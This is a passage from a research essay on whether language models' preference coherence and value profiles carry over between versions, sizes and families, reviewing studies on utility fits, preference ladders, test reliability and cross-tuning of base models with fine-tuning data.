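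The requirements also rank the models differently, so which model seems more coherent depends on the requirement used. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score for independence, but its preferences fitted a simple utility function best among the seven open-weight models, with the function accounting for 98% of the variation in their strength. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score for independence and the poorest fit of the seven, at 89%. One reason may be that Gemma's choices respond about 38 times as strongly as Llama's to a given difference in value, so anything that affects Gemma's preferences may also change its odds of choosing an option more.

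These portfolios differ in just two numbers, and one portfolio can be better than another on both. The nearly perfect transitivity may not carry over to moral principles, which have no such common scale.

### Improving an option step by step

A utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting how a model would choose among new options. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this with series of gradually improving options. They started with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. They kept 100 of these seven-step ladders after using GPT-5.5 to check that each step was an improvement.

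Each model compared every step with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model should prefer the fifth step to a given statement at least as often as it prefers the fourth step to that statement. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement produces a curve of seven win rates, which passes if it never falls. For example, a curve fails if it rises from 0.10 to 0.50 over the first four steps, dips to 0.48 and then climbs to 0.90. Each model produced 3,000 curves.

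Ajayi and colleagues also tested how many curves showed a statistically clear trend, which allows for small dips. These are the results for ten of their 16 configurations:

| Model | Reasoning | Curves that never fall | Curves with a clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | Off | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | On | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | On | 70.7% | 75.8% |
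| Llama 3.1 8B | Off | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | Off | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | Off | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 base | Off | 10.1% | 87.4% |

When the post-trained models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 90.8% to 99.4% of the time. GPT-5.4 was right 99.4% of the time with reasoning on, yet about four in ten of its curves contained a dip, so its direct comparisons conflicted with its choices against other statements.

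Coherence also did not consistently rise with scale. GPT-5.4-Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation might make a student more coherent than its teacher, which would be an exception to the usual inheritance of traits, but they did not compare a documented teacher with its student. Reasoning made a large difference within the GPT-5.4 family, raising Nano's score from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it lowered the GLM hybrid's score.

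This test can also rank models unfairly because a flat curve never falls. A model therefore passes if it prefers every step of the ladder to the fixed statement, or none of them. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curve was notably flat, and only 58.0% of its curves showed a clear trend. Nano without reasoning responded to the steps in 86.1% of cases, so its curves had many more opportunities to fall. The comparison is fair only if the fixed statements are about equally close to the ladders in each model's own ordering.

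In the last row of the table, 10.1% of the GLM base model's curves passed, compared with 79.5% of the hybrid's. This gap may not mean that post-training creates coherence, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from its probabilities, not from the answers it gave. A fall in probability from 0.700 to 0.699 counts as a dip, but it would probably go unnoticed in sampled answers. A third measure rates how closely each curve fits a steady trend, on a scale from 0 to 1, and on it the base model scored 0.964 and the hybrid 0.957. The base model may therefore have been about as orderly as the hybrid, with many tiny dips.

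### Does the score belong to the model or to the test?

A trait can vary with circumstances and still belong to a model, just as a person's blood pressure varies during the day but tends to be higher in some people than in others. But changing the test can affect coherence scores as much as changing the model. In Ajayi and colleagues' results, turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.4-Mini's score by 20 points, while the gap between Mini and GPT-5.4 was 13 points without reasoning and 16 with it. Subject matter had an even larger effect. With reasoning on, the average model passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species but only 39% of the time on ladders about personal freedom, though there were only four ladders on the first subject and three on the second.

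*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task in which a choice appeared. It collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models as they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Across 50 outcomes from many subjects, the broad ordering stayed much the same, but the ordering within subjects changed considerably. The rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. For example, a model that treated ten of one thing as worth one of another in a news article might require about 25 in a school essay.

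Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were stable across languages, wordings, option labels and long stretches of unrelated computer code. This is compatible with preferences that vary by task. Unrelated code does not change the model's task, while an essay for a teacher may call for different judgments than a Reddit post.

Context effects of this kind are stronger evidence about a model's preferences than about its coherence. A model could rank the options consistently within each context but differently across contexts. If a researcher pooled those choices, they might contain cycles, as a mixture of rankings can. Trhlik and colleagues also compared how five models ranked countries in different contexts. They found significant differences in 33 of 60 tests for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive model, and in 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B, the least sensitive.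 Five models provide only weak evidence of a trend, but a more capable model may adapt more to its task and so appear less consistent when a researcher pools contexts.

A model's forced choices may also differ from what it writes freely. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest utility, as fitted to its forced choices. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. That is probably well above chance when there are many options, but the fitted utilities still don't explain a large share of the answers.

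In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of US citizens. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of open-ended questions on which it named the option it ranked highest fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%. Its preferences had changed considerably, but they guided its open-ended answers almost as much as before. This fits the idea that a model can acquire new preferences and keep much of the organization of its choices, though the evidence comes from one model and an indirect measure.

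A model's answers have no consequences for it in any of these experiments. A model that consistently says it prefers a kayak to a horse might not do anything differently to get the kayak. Researchers could test this by offering the preferred outcome as a reward for a tedious task and measuring whether the model works longer or more carefully. If it doesn't, its stated preferences could be coherent without acting as incentives, and an offspring that inherited them would have a consistent way of answering questions rather than a set of goals.

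### Coherence as systematic error

Anthropic's "hot mess" study uses the word coherence in another sense, for the share of a model's error that is systematic rather than random. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that answers 110 every time makes a purely systematic error. A model that answers 90 half of the time and 110 the other half is right on average, so its error is purely random. For repeated numerical answers, the average squared error splits into two parts:

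$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{systematic share} = \frac{\text{bias}^2}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. The systematic share, meaning the fraction of error that comes from bias, is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

This differs from having one consistent ordering. A model could make the same circular choices every time, or it could have a stable ordering and still make random slips during a long task. Measuring the systematic share of error also requires a right answer or a goal, and a choice between a kayak and a horse has neither.

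Critics dispute the study's results on scale, and a ratio of this kind is easy to misread. If a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, and a large model has 10 for both, the large model makes a fifth of the error and has half the variance. But bias accounts for 50% of its error, compared with 80% for the small model, so by this definition the large model is less coherent. Reporting the bias and variance separately would make this clear. A rise in the random share of error doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' finding that preferences become more orderly with scale, because that finding isn't about error.

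### Why an unreliable test hides inheritance

Even a model whose coherence never changes will get slightly different scores on different occasions. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores, across a group of models, that reflects real differences between them:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}}+V_{\text{error}}}$$

If a test has a reliability of 0.6, 60% of the variation in scores is real and 40% is measurement error.

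Measurement error makes a parent and its offspring look less alike than they are. It adds to the variation in both sets of scores, but if the errors are independent, it adds nothing to the tendency of the two scores to rise and fall together. The correlation between the measured scores is therefore

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{parent}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{offspring}}}$$

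If the true correlation is 0.9 and both tests have a reliability of 0.6, the measured correlation is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. A researcher who ignored reliability might conclude that parents and offspring are only moderately similar in coherence when they are very similar.

Dividing 0.54 by 0.6 recovers the true figure of 0.9 only if the reliability estimate is accurate, so uncertainty about the test's reliability also makes the estimate of inheritance uncertain. A mistaken reliability estimate of 0.5 would give a corrected correlation of 1.08, which is impossible, while an estimate of 0.8 would give 0.68.

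Wasson and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how reliable a single pass-or-fail result is. Swapping the order of the scenarios changed whether the model had a consistent ranking in eight of 30 cases, so the two results agreed 73% of the time. Since 60% of all tests passed, unrelated results would agree 52% of the time. Correcting for chance, as error consistency does for shared mistakes, gives (0.73 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.44. A model's score over many sets would be more reliable, but five models are too few for a good estimate of how much more.

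Reliability also depends on which models the researchers compare. Suppose measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.02. In a varied group of models whose true coherence has a standard deviation of 0.05, reliability is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0004), or 0.86. Among the most advanced models, where the true standard deviation might be only 0.01, the same test has a reliability of 0.2. Even if these models passed on their coherence perfectly, the measured correlation between parents and offspring would be 0.2.

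Errors can also bias the result in the other direction. If a parent and its offspring both favor the letter A, or both misread the same few questions, their scores will share some errors, contrary to what the formula assumes. Coherence could then look inherited when the offspring has only inherited a habit that affects the test.

### What a score needs for comparing generations

A parent model and its offspring need to answer the same questions under the same conditions, including the amount of reasoning, the wording, any hidden instructions and the way researchers read off the choices. If researchers select pairs adaptively, both models need to answer every pair that either received. Comparing a base model's probabilities with a post-trained model's sampled answers doesn't meet this requirement, but researchers can collect probabilities from both or ask both for answers in a format that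 a base model can complete.

The questions should also be about equally difficult for both models. Otherwise, an offspring could seem to have gained coherence when it had only become more decisive or its preferences had moved away from the listed options. One approach is to estimate each model's utilities from half of its choices, then use the other half to compare the models only on pairs of options whose estimated utilities are about equally far apart for both. Reversing all of a model's choices should not change its coherence score.

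Researchers can check these properties before testing any real model by scoring simulated choosers whose coherence they know. These might include one that flips coins, one that always answers "A", one with a single noisy preference ranking and one that switches between several rankings. A good measure would distinguish the last two. Averaging over both presentation orders makes the first two look the same, so sensitivity to order needs its own score. Sensitivity to context and sensitivity to irrelevant options also need separate scores, because an offspring model might inherit one of these weaknesses and not another.

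The test must be hard enough that advanced models don't all score near the maximum, and researchers should report its reliability for the kind of models they are comparing. They can measure reliability by splitting the questions randomly into two halves and repeating the test on different days. If they then give one half to parent models and the other to their offspring, they won't mistake a shared misreading of particular questions for inherited coherence. A shared preference for the letter A could still be mistaken for it unless each pair of options appears in both orders.

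## Do successive versions and different families share preferences?

A preference profile is the set of choices a model makes over a fixed list of options, or the utilities fitted to those choices. If the fourth and fifth versions of a model have similar profiles, the fifth may have inherited its preferences from the fourth. But models from rival companies may also have similar profiles, so the similarity is weak evidence of inheritance until researchers know how similar profiles are across families.

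### Comparing two profiles

As in a test of coherence, both models need to see the same options in the same prompts, with each pair in both orders. Researchers then fit a utility to each option and measure how closely the two lists rise and fall together. If option $i$ has utility $u_i$ for one model and $v_i$ for the other, and $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the averages, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2}}$$

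Cosine similarity uses the same formula as correlation but doesn't subtract each model's average utility, so it can be misleading. Suppose one model gives three options utilities of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1. Their preferences are exactly opposite and their correlation is −1, but their cosine similarity is 0.71. The two measures agree if each model's utilities average zero.

Suppose that the preferences of versions 4 and 5 of a model have a correlation of 0.85, and that version 4 has an average correlation of 0.78 with models that other companies released at about the same time as version 5. Family membership could then explain only the 0.07 difference, so the 0.85 alone could overstate the continuity between versions. The comparison models should be about as recent as version 5 because newer models tend to be more capable and to learn from more recent text, whatever their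 family.

Even the 0.07 may not come from weights or text inherited from version 4, since the two versions also share a developer and its methods. But some of the 0.78 could come from descent if the companies trained their models on one another's outputs. Measurement error also limits how high the correlations can be. If version 4 correlates at only 0.88 with itself when researchers test it twice, 0.85 is close to the highest value they could expect.

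### Larger models have more similar utilities

Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities they had fitted for 500 possible events across every pair of models in their study. Cosine similarity was much higher among the more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a general knowledge test. They also compared each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and found that utilities for the same event differed less among more capable models.

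They call this trend utility convergence and hypothesize that overlapping pretraining data drives it. They say the trend holds across different classes of model. However, the analysis doesn't separate pairs within a family from pairs in different families, and most of the open models belonged to the Llama or Qwen families. Some of the similarity could therefore come from comparing models in the same family.

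Part of the trend could also come from larger models choosing more coherently, even if their underlying preferences are no more alike. Small models choose more erratically, so their fitted utilities contain more noise, which lowers correlations. Suppose the true utilities of any two models have a correlation of 0.8. If only half of the variance in small models' measured utilities is real, two small models will have a measured correlation of 0.4. If the share is 90% for large models, two large models will have a measured correlation of 0.72. Correcting the correlations for reliability would show how much of the trend remains.

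Mazeika and colleagues also found that most models formed a tight cluster in their preferences among 150 US policy proposals. They compared the models with more than 30 politicians and party averages, whose preferences they simulated with Llama 3.3 70B. Almost any set of assistants might look uniform next to people with such varied politics. The cluster doesn't show whether two Llama models are closer to each other than to a GPT model.

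### Family, generation and size

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) estimated the effects of family, generation and size separately. They tested twelve models from 2022 to 2024, three each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families: a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one. The models answered six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, 100 times each.

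In one preference question, a model first receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure gain of $500 and a coin flip for $1,000 or nothing. It then receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a coin flip to lose $1,000 or nothing. In both cases, the sure option leaves it with $1,500, and the coin flip leaves it with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure gain but gamble to avoid the loss. Bini and colleagues classified this pattern as human-like, choosing the sure option both times as rational, and anything else as "other".

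The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in the probability of each type of answer. Asterisks mark estimates that are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Change | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older to newer model | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Smaller to larger model | −33 | +22* | +24 | −16 |
| GPT to Claude | −13* | −5* | −10* | +13* |
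| GPT to Gemini | −23 | +17 | −8* | +1* |
| GPT to Llama | +8* | −14* | −25 | +21 |

Families differ, but moving to a newer generation changes the answers at least as much as moving from GPT to any other family. This comparison rests on few models and questions, and the 100 repetitions add little evidence because the models usually gave the same type of answer every time. Size is also hard to separate from generation. Bini and colleagues count GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although it came out a year later and had a higher MMLU score.

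The published results allow a rough comparison between profiles, although these estimates don't measure how alike two profiles are. On the six preference questions, Claude 3 Opus usually gave the same type of answer as GPT-4 on two, Llama 3 70B on three and Gemini 1.5 Pro on five. It matched its predecessor, Claude 2, on at most three, because Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four questions and Claude 2 to only one. By this crude count, Claude 2 was no closer to Opus than the average rival was.

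The contrast is sharper for beliefs. On each of the ten questions, most of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were rational. The same was true of GPT-4 on eight or nine questions, depending on how one counts a nearly even split, but of Gemini 1.0 Pro on only two. Capability is a likely reason, since these questions have right answers.

The $500 question also bears on coherence, because a model that prefers certainty in one case and gambles in the other treats identical outcomes differently. Newer models seem less coherent by this standard, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models come closer to expected utility. However, the share of "rational" answers is not a coherence score, because that category also requires a dislike of risk. A model that gambled both times would be consistent, but its answers would count as "other".

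### Values that change between releases

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave 106 models questions based on the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Each model received 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios. The researchers converted the answers into scores for ten basic values, such as achievement, tradition and security, and compared them with those of about 95,000 people. These are their results for eight of the models:

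| Model | Three strongest values | Distance from average person | Spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism | 1.079 | 0.099 |
| GPT-4o | Stimulation, universalism, achievement | 0.952 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction | 1.027 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism | 0.974 | 0.150 |
| Kimi K2 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism | 0.945 | 0.147 |
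| Qwen2.5-3B | Achievement, benevolence, hedonism | 0.696 | 0.210 |
| Qwen3-4B | Achievement, benevolence, universalism | 0.750 | 0.169 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Achievement, benevolence, hedonism | 0.684 | 0.067 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that successive releases in a family have divergent values. The table partly supports this, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 share only one of their three strongest values. But it also shows why other families need to be compared. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the same top three values, in the same order, as Kimi K2, another company's model. Qwen2.5-3B matches Llama 3.2 3B exactly but shares only two of the three with Qwen3-4B.

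The models' distances from the average person show some sign of family likeness. The six GPT models listed range from 0.95 to 1.14, compared with 0.61 and 0.64 for two Claude models and 1.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, two models can be equally far from the average person in opposite directions, so similar distances do not prove similar values.

The researchers also report that models' answers become more tightly clustered with each generation. This may be true from GPT-2 to GPT-5 overall, but the table shows no steady decline in spread among the later GPT models, and GPT-5 has the largest spread of the four. A smaller spread also would not prove greater coherence.

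A newer release can also do worse than its predecessors on some measures. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked them to complete another as that person. The newest of three Llama releases did worst on two of the three main measures. The test measures how well models imitate people, not the models' own preferences, but the result is a reason not to assume that a behavior in one release will carry over to the next.

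### Disagreement between sizes of one family

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Huang, Diggans and colleagues tested models of different sizes instead of successive versions. They asked nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families which of 300 US airports a traveler would choose as a destination. Each model had to state probabilities for its choices. To compare two models' probabilities $P$ and $Q$, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

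$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}$$

which is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they overlap less.

Across 20 kinds of traveler, the divergence between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights was 0.36. Their most likely destination was the same only 30% of the time, and they never had the same top five. The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion weights, differed more from both, with divergences of 0.47 and 0.50.

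Divergences within the Qwen and Mistral families ranged from 0.14 to 0.28, but these figures came from a single departure airport. The Llama divergences fell to between 0.17 and 0.33 when Huang and colleagues measured them the same way, so the three families are comparable. The lowest figures may be partly noise, because consecutive answers from a single model differed by about 0.08 to 0.19 on average.

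The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. This is clear for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but not for the two larger models. Their divergence of 0.36 is too close to the 0.33 produced by changing the traveler's age to tell which effect is greater.

### Why the findings conflict

The disagreement between Llama models of different sizes is consistent with utility convergence. If preferences converge as capability grows, a small model should differ from a large one even within a family, while the large ones should be closer together. The Llama results show this pattern, but they contradict the idea that all members of a family inherit one fixed set of preferences.

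Whether two models appear to agree can also depend on the measure. Suppose two models rank 300 airports identically, except that one model's top five are swapped with its sixth to tenth in the other's ranking. The models share none of their five favorites, yet the correlation between their rankings is above 0.999. Two models can likewise have similar utilities across 500 events but different favorites. Many pairs of events are also easy to rank, such as receiving a kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth, whereas two airports may be about equally attractive.

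The tasks differ too. Mazeika and colleagues asked models which state of the world they would prefer, while Huang and colleagues asked where someone else would fly. A model could answer the second question from its knowledge of travelers, without any preference of its own.

Finally, whether models look similar depends on what they are compared with. Zhang and colleagues found that models from different companies cluster at the edge of the range of human values, but also that successive releases differ from one another. Both can be true, because models that look alike when compared with humans can still differ when compared with each other. To find out whether preferences carry over within a family, researchers need to compare successive versions with models from other families released around the same time, on the same scale. The crude count by Bini and colleagues comes closest, but it uses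 only six questions and old models.

### Coherence scores for successive versions

Even a thorough comparison of profiles would not show whether coherence persists from parent to offspring. To estimate how much it persists, researchers need coherence scores for many parent-offspring pairs on the same test. The coherence tests by Ajayi, Wasson and their colleagues provide few such scores because they mostly compare sizes, reasoning settings or developers.

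Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) report coherence scores for one pair of successive model versions in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts also gave a deadline by which the money had to arrive to count. When the deadline was one, two or five years, only the six-month option would pay in time. The coherence score is the share of these prompts on which a model chose that option.

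The pair consists of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later refresh that works only without reasoning. Two models from other families are included for comparison:

| Result | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the ten-year option when there was no deadline | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| Coherence score | 24% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Made the same choice after the options were swapped (two-year deadline) | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |

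The later Qwen model's coherence score was double its predecessor's, but with these deadlines it nearly always picked whichever option came first. Since the six-month option came first in half of the prompts, this habit was enough for a score of 50%. The older model gave more wrong answers but was less affected by the order. Which version is more coherent therefore depends on whether coherence means meeting the deadline or choosing the same option in both orders.

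In contrast, the preference for the ten-year option hardly changed when there was no deadline. This is a small example of a preference that persists while the consistency of a model's choices changes. But it is weak evidence of inheritance, because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same preference.

The score also measures something narrower than consistency, since a model that always took the ten-year option would rank the two options consistently but score zero. The test is too easy for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored 100%, so their scores show no differences for ancestry to explain.

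Two models from the same family can both have perfect coherence scores on one set of questions but differ greatly in consistency on another. When there was no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time if it came second, but only 17% of the time if it came first. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 96% and 92%.

One pair of versions is far too little data to estimate inheritance, particularly when the newer version's score reflects a tendency to pick the first option.

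### An impression of less coherent personas

nostalgebraist's LessWrong post *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* describes an impression that assistants' personas have become less coherent even as the models have become more capable. This impression is personal and not based on measurement. To nostalgebraist, older chat models seem strikingly "mode-collapsed", meaning that their outputs fall into a narrow range.

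This may be compatible with the finding that larger models' choices fit a utility function better. A persona can seem incoherent because its tone or character varies between conversations, even if the model ranks the same options the same way each time. An older assistant with an unvarying manner could still make circular choices. Trhlik and colleagues' results tentatively suggest that a capable model may also adjust more to each task, which a reader comparing its answers across tasks might see as inconsistency. To test the impression, researchers could show people unlabeled conversations with older and newer models, ask whether each set seems to come from one character, and compare those ratings with the models' scores on forced choices.

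## Does a trait follow the base model or the fine-tuning data?

When two versions of a model are equally coherent, the similarity could come from a shared base model or from similar fine-tuning data, and comparing the finished versions can't distinguish these causes. *Whose Norms?* (2026) had this problem when comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Llama and Qwen became more willing to allow for personal preferences after post-training, and the shifts differed between families. But the developers only outlined their post-training, so the paper calls its explanation correlational.

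Biologists have the same problem with animals, because parents usually supply both genes and upbringing. They can separate the two by moving some of the young to foster parents and checking which pair the young come to resemble. For language models, the base model corresponds to the birth parents and the fine-tuning data to the foster home. Researchers can also copy a base model's weights and fine-tune each copy on different data, which is like raising the same animal in both homes.

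### Exchanging the data between OLMo and T5

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, call this exchange cross-tuning. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, which are collections of requests with suitable answers. Earlier developers had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, which contains conversations, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the training examples, for a total of 12 models.

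Every model was tested for 32 cognitive biases, using 1,000 test cases each for 30 of them. Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. In the test for anchoring, for example, a manager decides what share of some equipment to devote to a new procedure. One version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model chooses a higher share in that version than in the other, the irrelevant number has influenced it. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic difference and a positive score means a bias in the expected, human direction.

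Each model then had a list of 32 scores, and Itzhak and colleagues asked whether the lists grouped more naturally by base or by dataset. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For a single model, it is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other models in its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the models in the other group. If $a$ is 9 and $b$ is 10, $s$ is 0.1. The score for a whole grouping is the average over all models. A score near 1 means two tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap almost completely.

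The researchers also calculated the score from about 6,000 individual scenarios instead of 32 averages. As a check, they tested six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations.

| Grouping | OLMo and T5, by bias | OLMo and T5, by scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
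| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Two groups found by an algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base worked better each time than grouping them by dataset. K-means was given neither the bases nor the datasets, yet its two groups in the scenario data matched the bases with two exceptions. For OLMo and T5, the score for grouping by base beat at least 95% of random relabelings in both analyses, while the score for grouping by dataset did so only in the scenario analysis. Itzhak and colleagues report no such test for Llama 2 and Mistral.

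A fine-tuned model's bias can depend on its base model even when the base model doesn't show that bias. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the OLMo and T5 base models both scored close to zero. After fine-tuning, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out.

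### Framing effects as failures of coherence

A treatment with a 90% survival rate has a 10% mortality rate, so a coherent model can't prefer it to an alternative under one description and reject it under the other. Status quo bias, a preference for whatever already exists, breaks the same rule if the model's choice between two plans depends on which one is already in place. This makes cross-tuning the closest existing test of whether coherence follows the base model or the fine-tuning data.

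It is still an indirect test. Some of the 32 biases have little to do with coherence. For example, a model that underestimates how long every project will take can still rank those projects in a consistent order. The tests also don't include checks for circular choices.

The groupings compare which biases the models have, not how biased they are overall. A model with a strong framing effect and no status quo bias could be as biased overall as a model with the reverse pattern, yet their lists of scores would be far apart. Overall bias differed little in this study. The published scores for the 32 biases have a mean absolute value of 0.11 for OLMo with Tulu-2, 0.10 for OLMo with Flan, 0.09 for T5 with Flan and 0.07 for T5 with Tulu-2. The base model therefore seems to affect which biases a model has more clearly than how biased it is overall.

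### Dividing the variation between base and data

A two-by-two design also allows researchers to estimate how much of the variation in a trait is due to each factor. Suppose four models have these scores on a coherence test:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 80 | 78 | 79 |
| Base B | 64 | 60 | 62 |
| Average | 72 | 69 | 70.5 |

The total variation is the sum of the squared differences between the four scores and their average, 70.5:

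$$9.5^2 + 7.5^2 + 6.5^2 + 10.5^2 = 299$$

To find the part due to the base, we replace each score with the average for its base. All four values are then 8.5 away from the overall average of 70.5, so their squared differences add up to 4 × 8.5², or 289. Doing the same with the dataset averages, which are 1.5 away from 70.5, gives 4 × 1.5², or 9. The remaining 1 of the total 299 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the data depends on the base. Here, switching from dataset 1 to dataset 2 lowers base A's score by two points and base B's by four. The base therefore accounts for 289/299, or about 97%, of the variation, and the data for about 3%.

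Like heritability, the 97% describes only the set of models measured, because the shares depend heavily on which bases and datasets the researchers chose. If they replace base B with one that scores 78 and 74, the datasets have the same effect as before, but the two bases are much more alike, so the base and the data account for 47% each. If they keep base B but replace dataset 2 with one that lowers both bases' scores by another 20 points, to 58 and 40, the data accounts for 65% and the base for 35%.

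Four single runs are also too few to distinguish these effects from random variation. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the three-point difference between the datasets has a standard error of 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

### How much did the base matter?

The same arithmetic puts the results for OLMo and T5 in perspective. Itzhak and colleagues also report the Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. For $n$ models in two groups, an index of $C$ means that the grouping accounts for this share of the variation:

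$$\text{share} = \frac{C}{C+n-2}$$

The index was 2.753 for grouping by base, 1.651 for grouping by dataset and 1.069 for random groups. With 12 models, this means that 22%, 14% and 10% of the variation was between groups. The base mattered more than the data, but most of the variation was within groups, where differences between seeds also contribute. It is therefore easy to read too much into the paper's conclusion that pretraining mainly shapes these biases.

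Individual biases could also follow either factor. These are the average scores over three seeds for two of the biases with the clearest splits:

| | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The base model accounts for 99% of the variation between the four average framing scores, and each of the six OLMo models scored higher than all six T5 models. For loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains), the fine-tuning data accounts for 95%, and every Tulu-2 model scored higher than every Flan model. A single answer for "bias" or for coherence may therefore be too simple.

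Even the framing result is uncertain. The original version of T5 fine-tuned on Flan scored 0.44, far above the new versions' average of 0.11 and above the original OLMo's 0.35. One reason may be that Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned the new versions with low-rank adaptation, which leaves a base model's weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, $W' = W + BA$ (up to a scaling factor). This saves computing power but limits how much fine-tuning can change the model, which might make the base model's influence look larger. They also reduced Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Across all the biases, the correlation between the new models' average scores and the original model's scores was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

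Ordinary fine-tuning updated all the weights of the Llama 2 and Mistral models, so this objection does not apply to the check on them. But there are only six of these models, and the groups that made them did not follow a common procedure. All four bases are small and old by current standards, and the controlled experiment used no preference optimization or reinforcement learning, which developers now use extensively. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining data, so "the base" covers all three differences.

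### Training aimed at a preference

Neither Tulu-2 nor Flan was meant to teach or remove a particular bias. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that data aimed directly at a trait can have a much larger effect. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often gave different answers. They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on eleven mixtures of these answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

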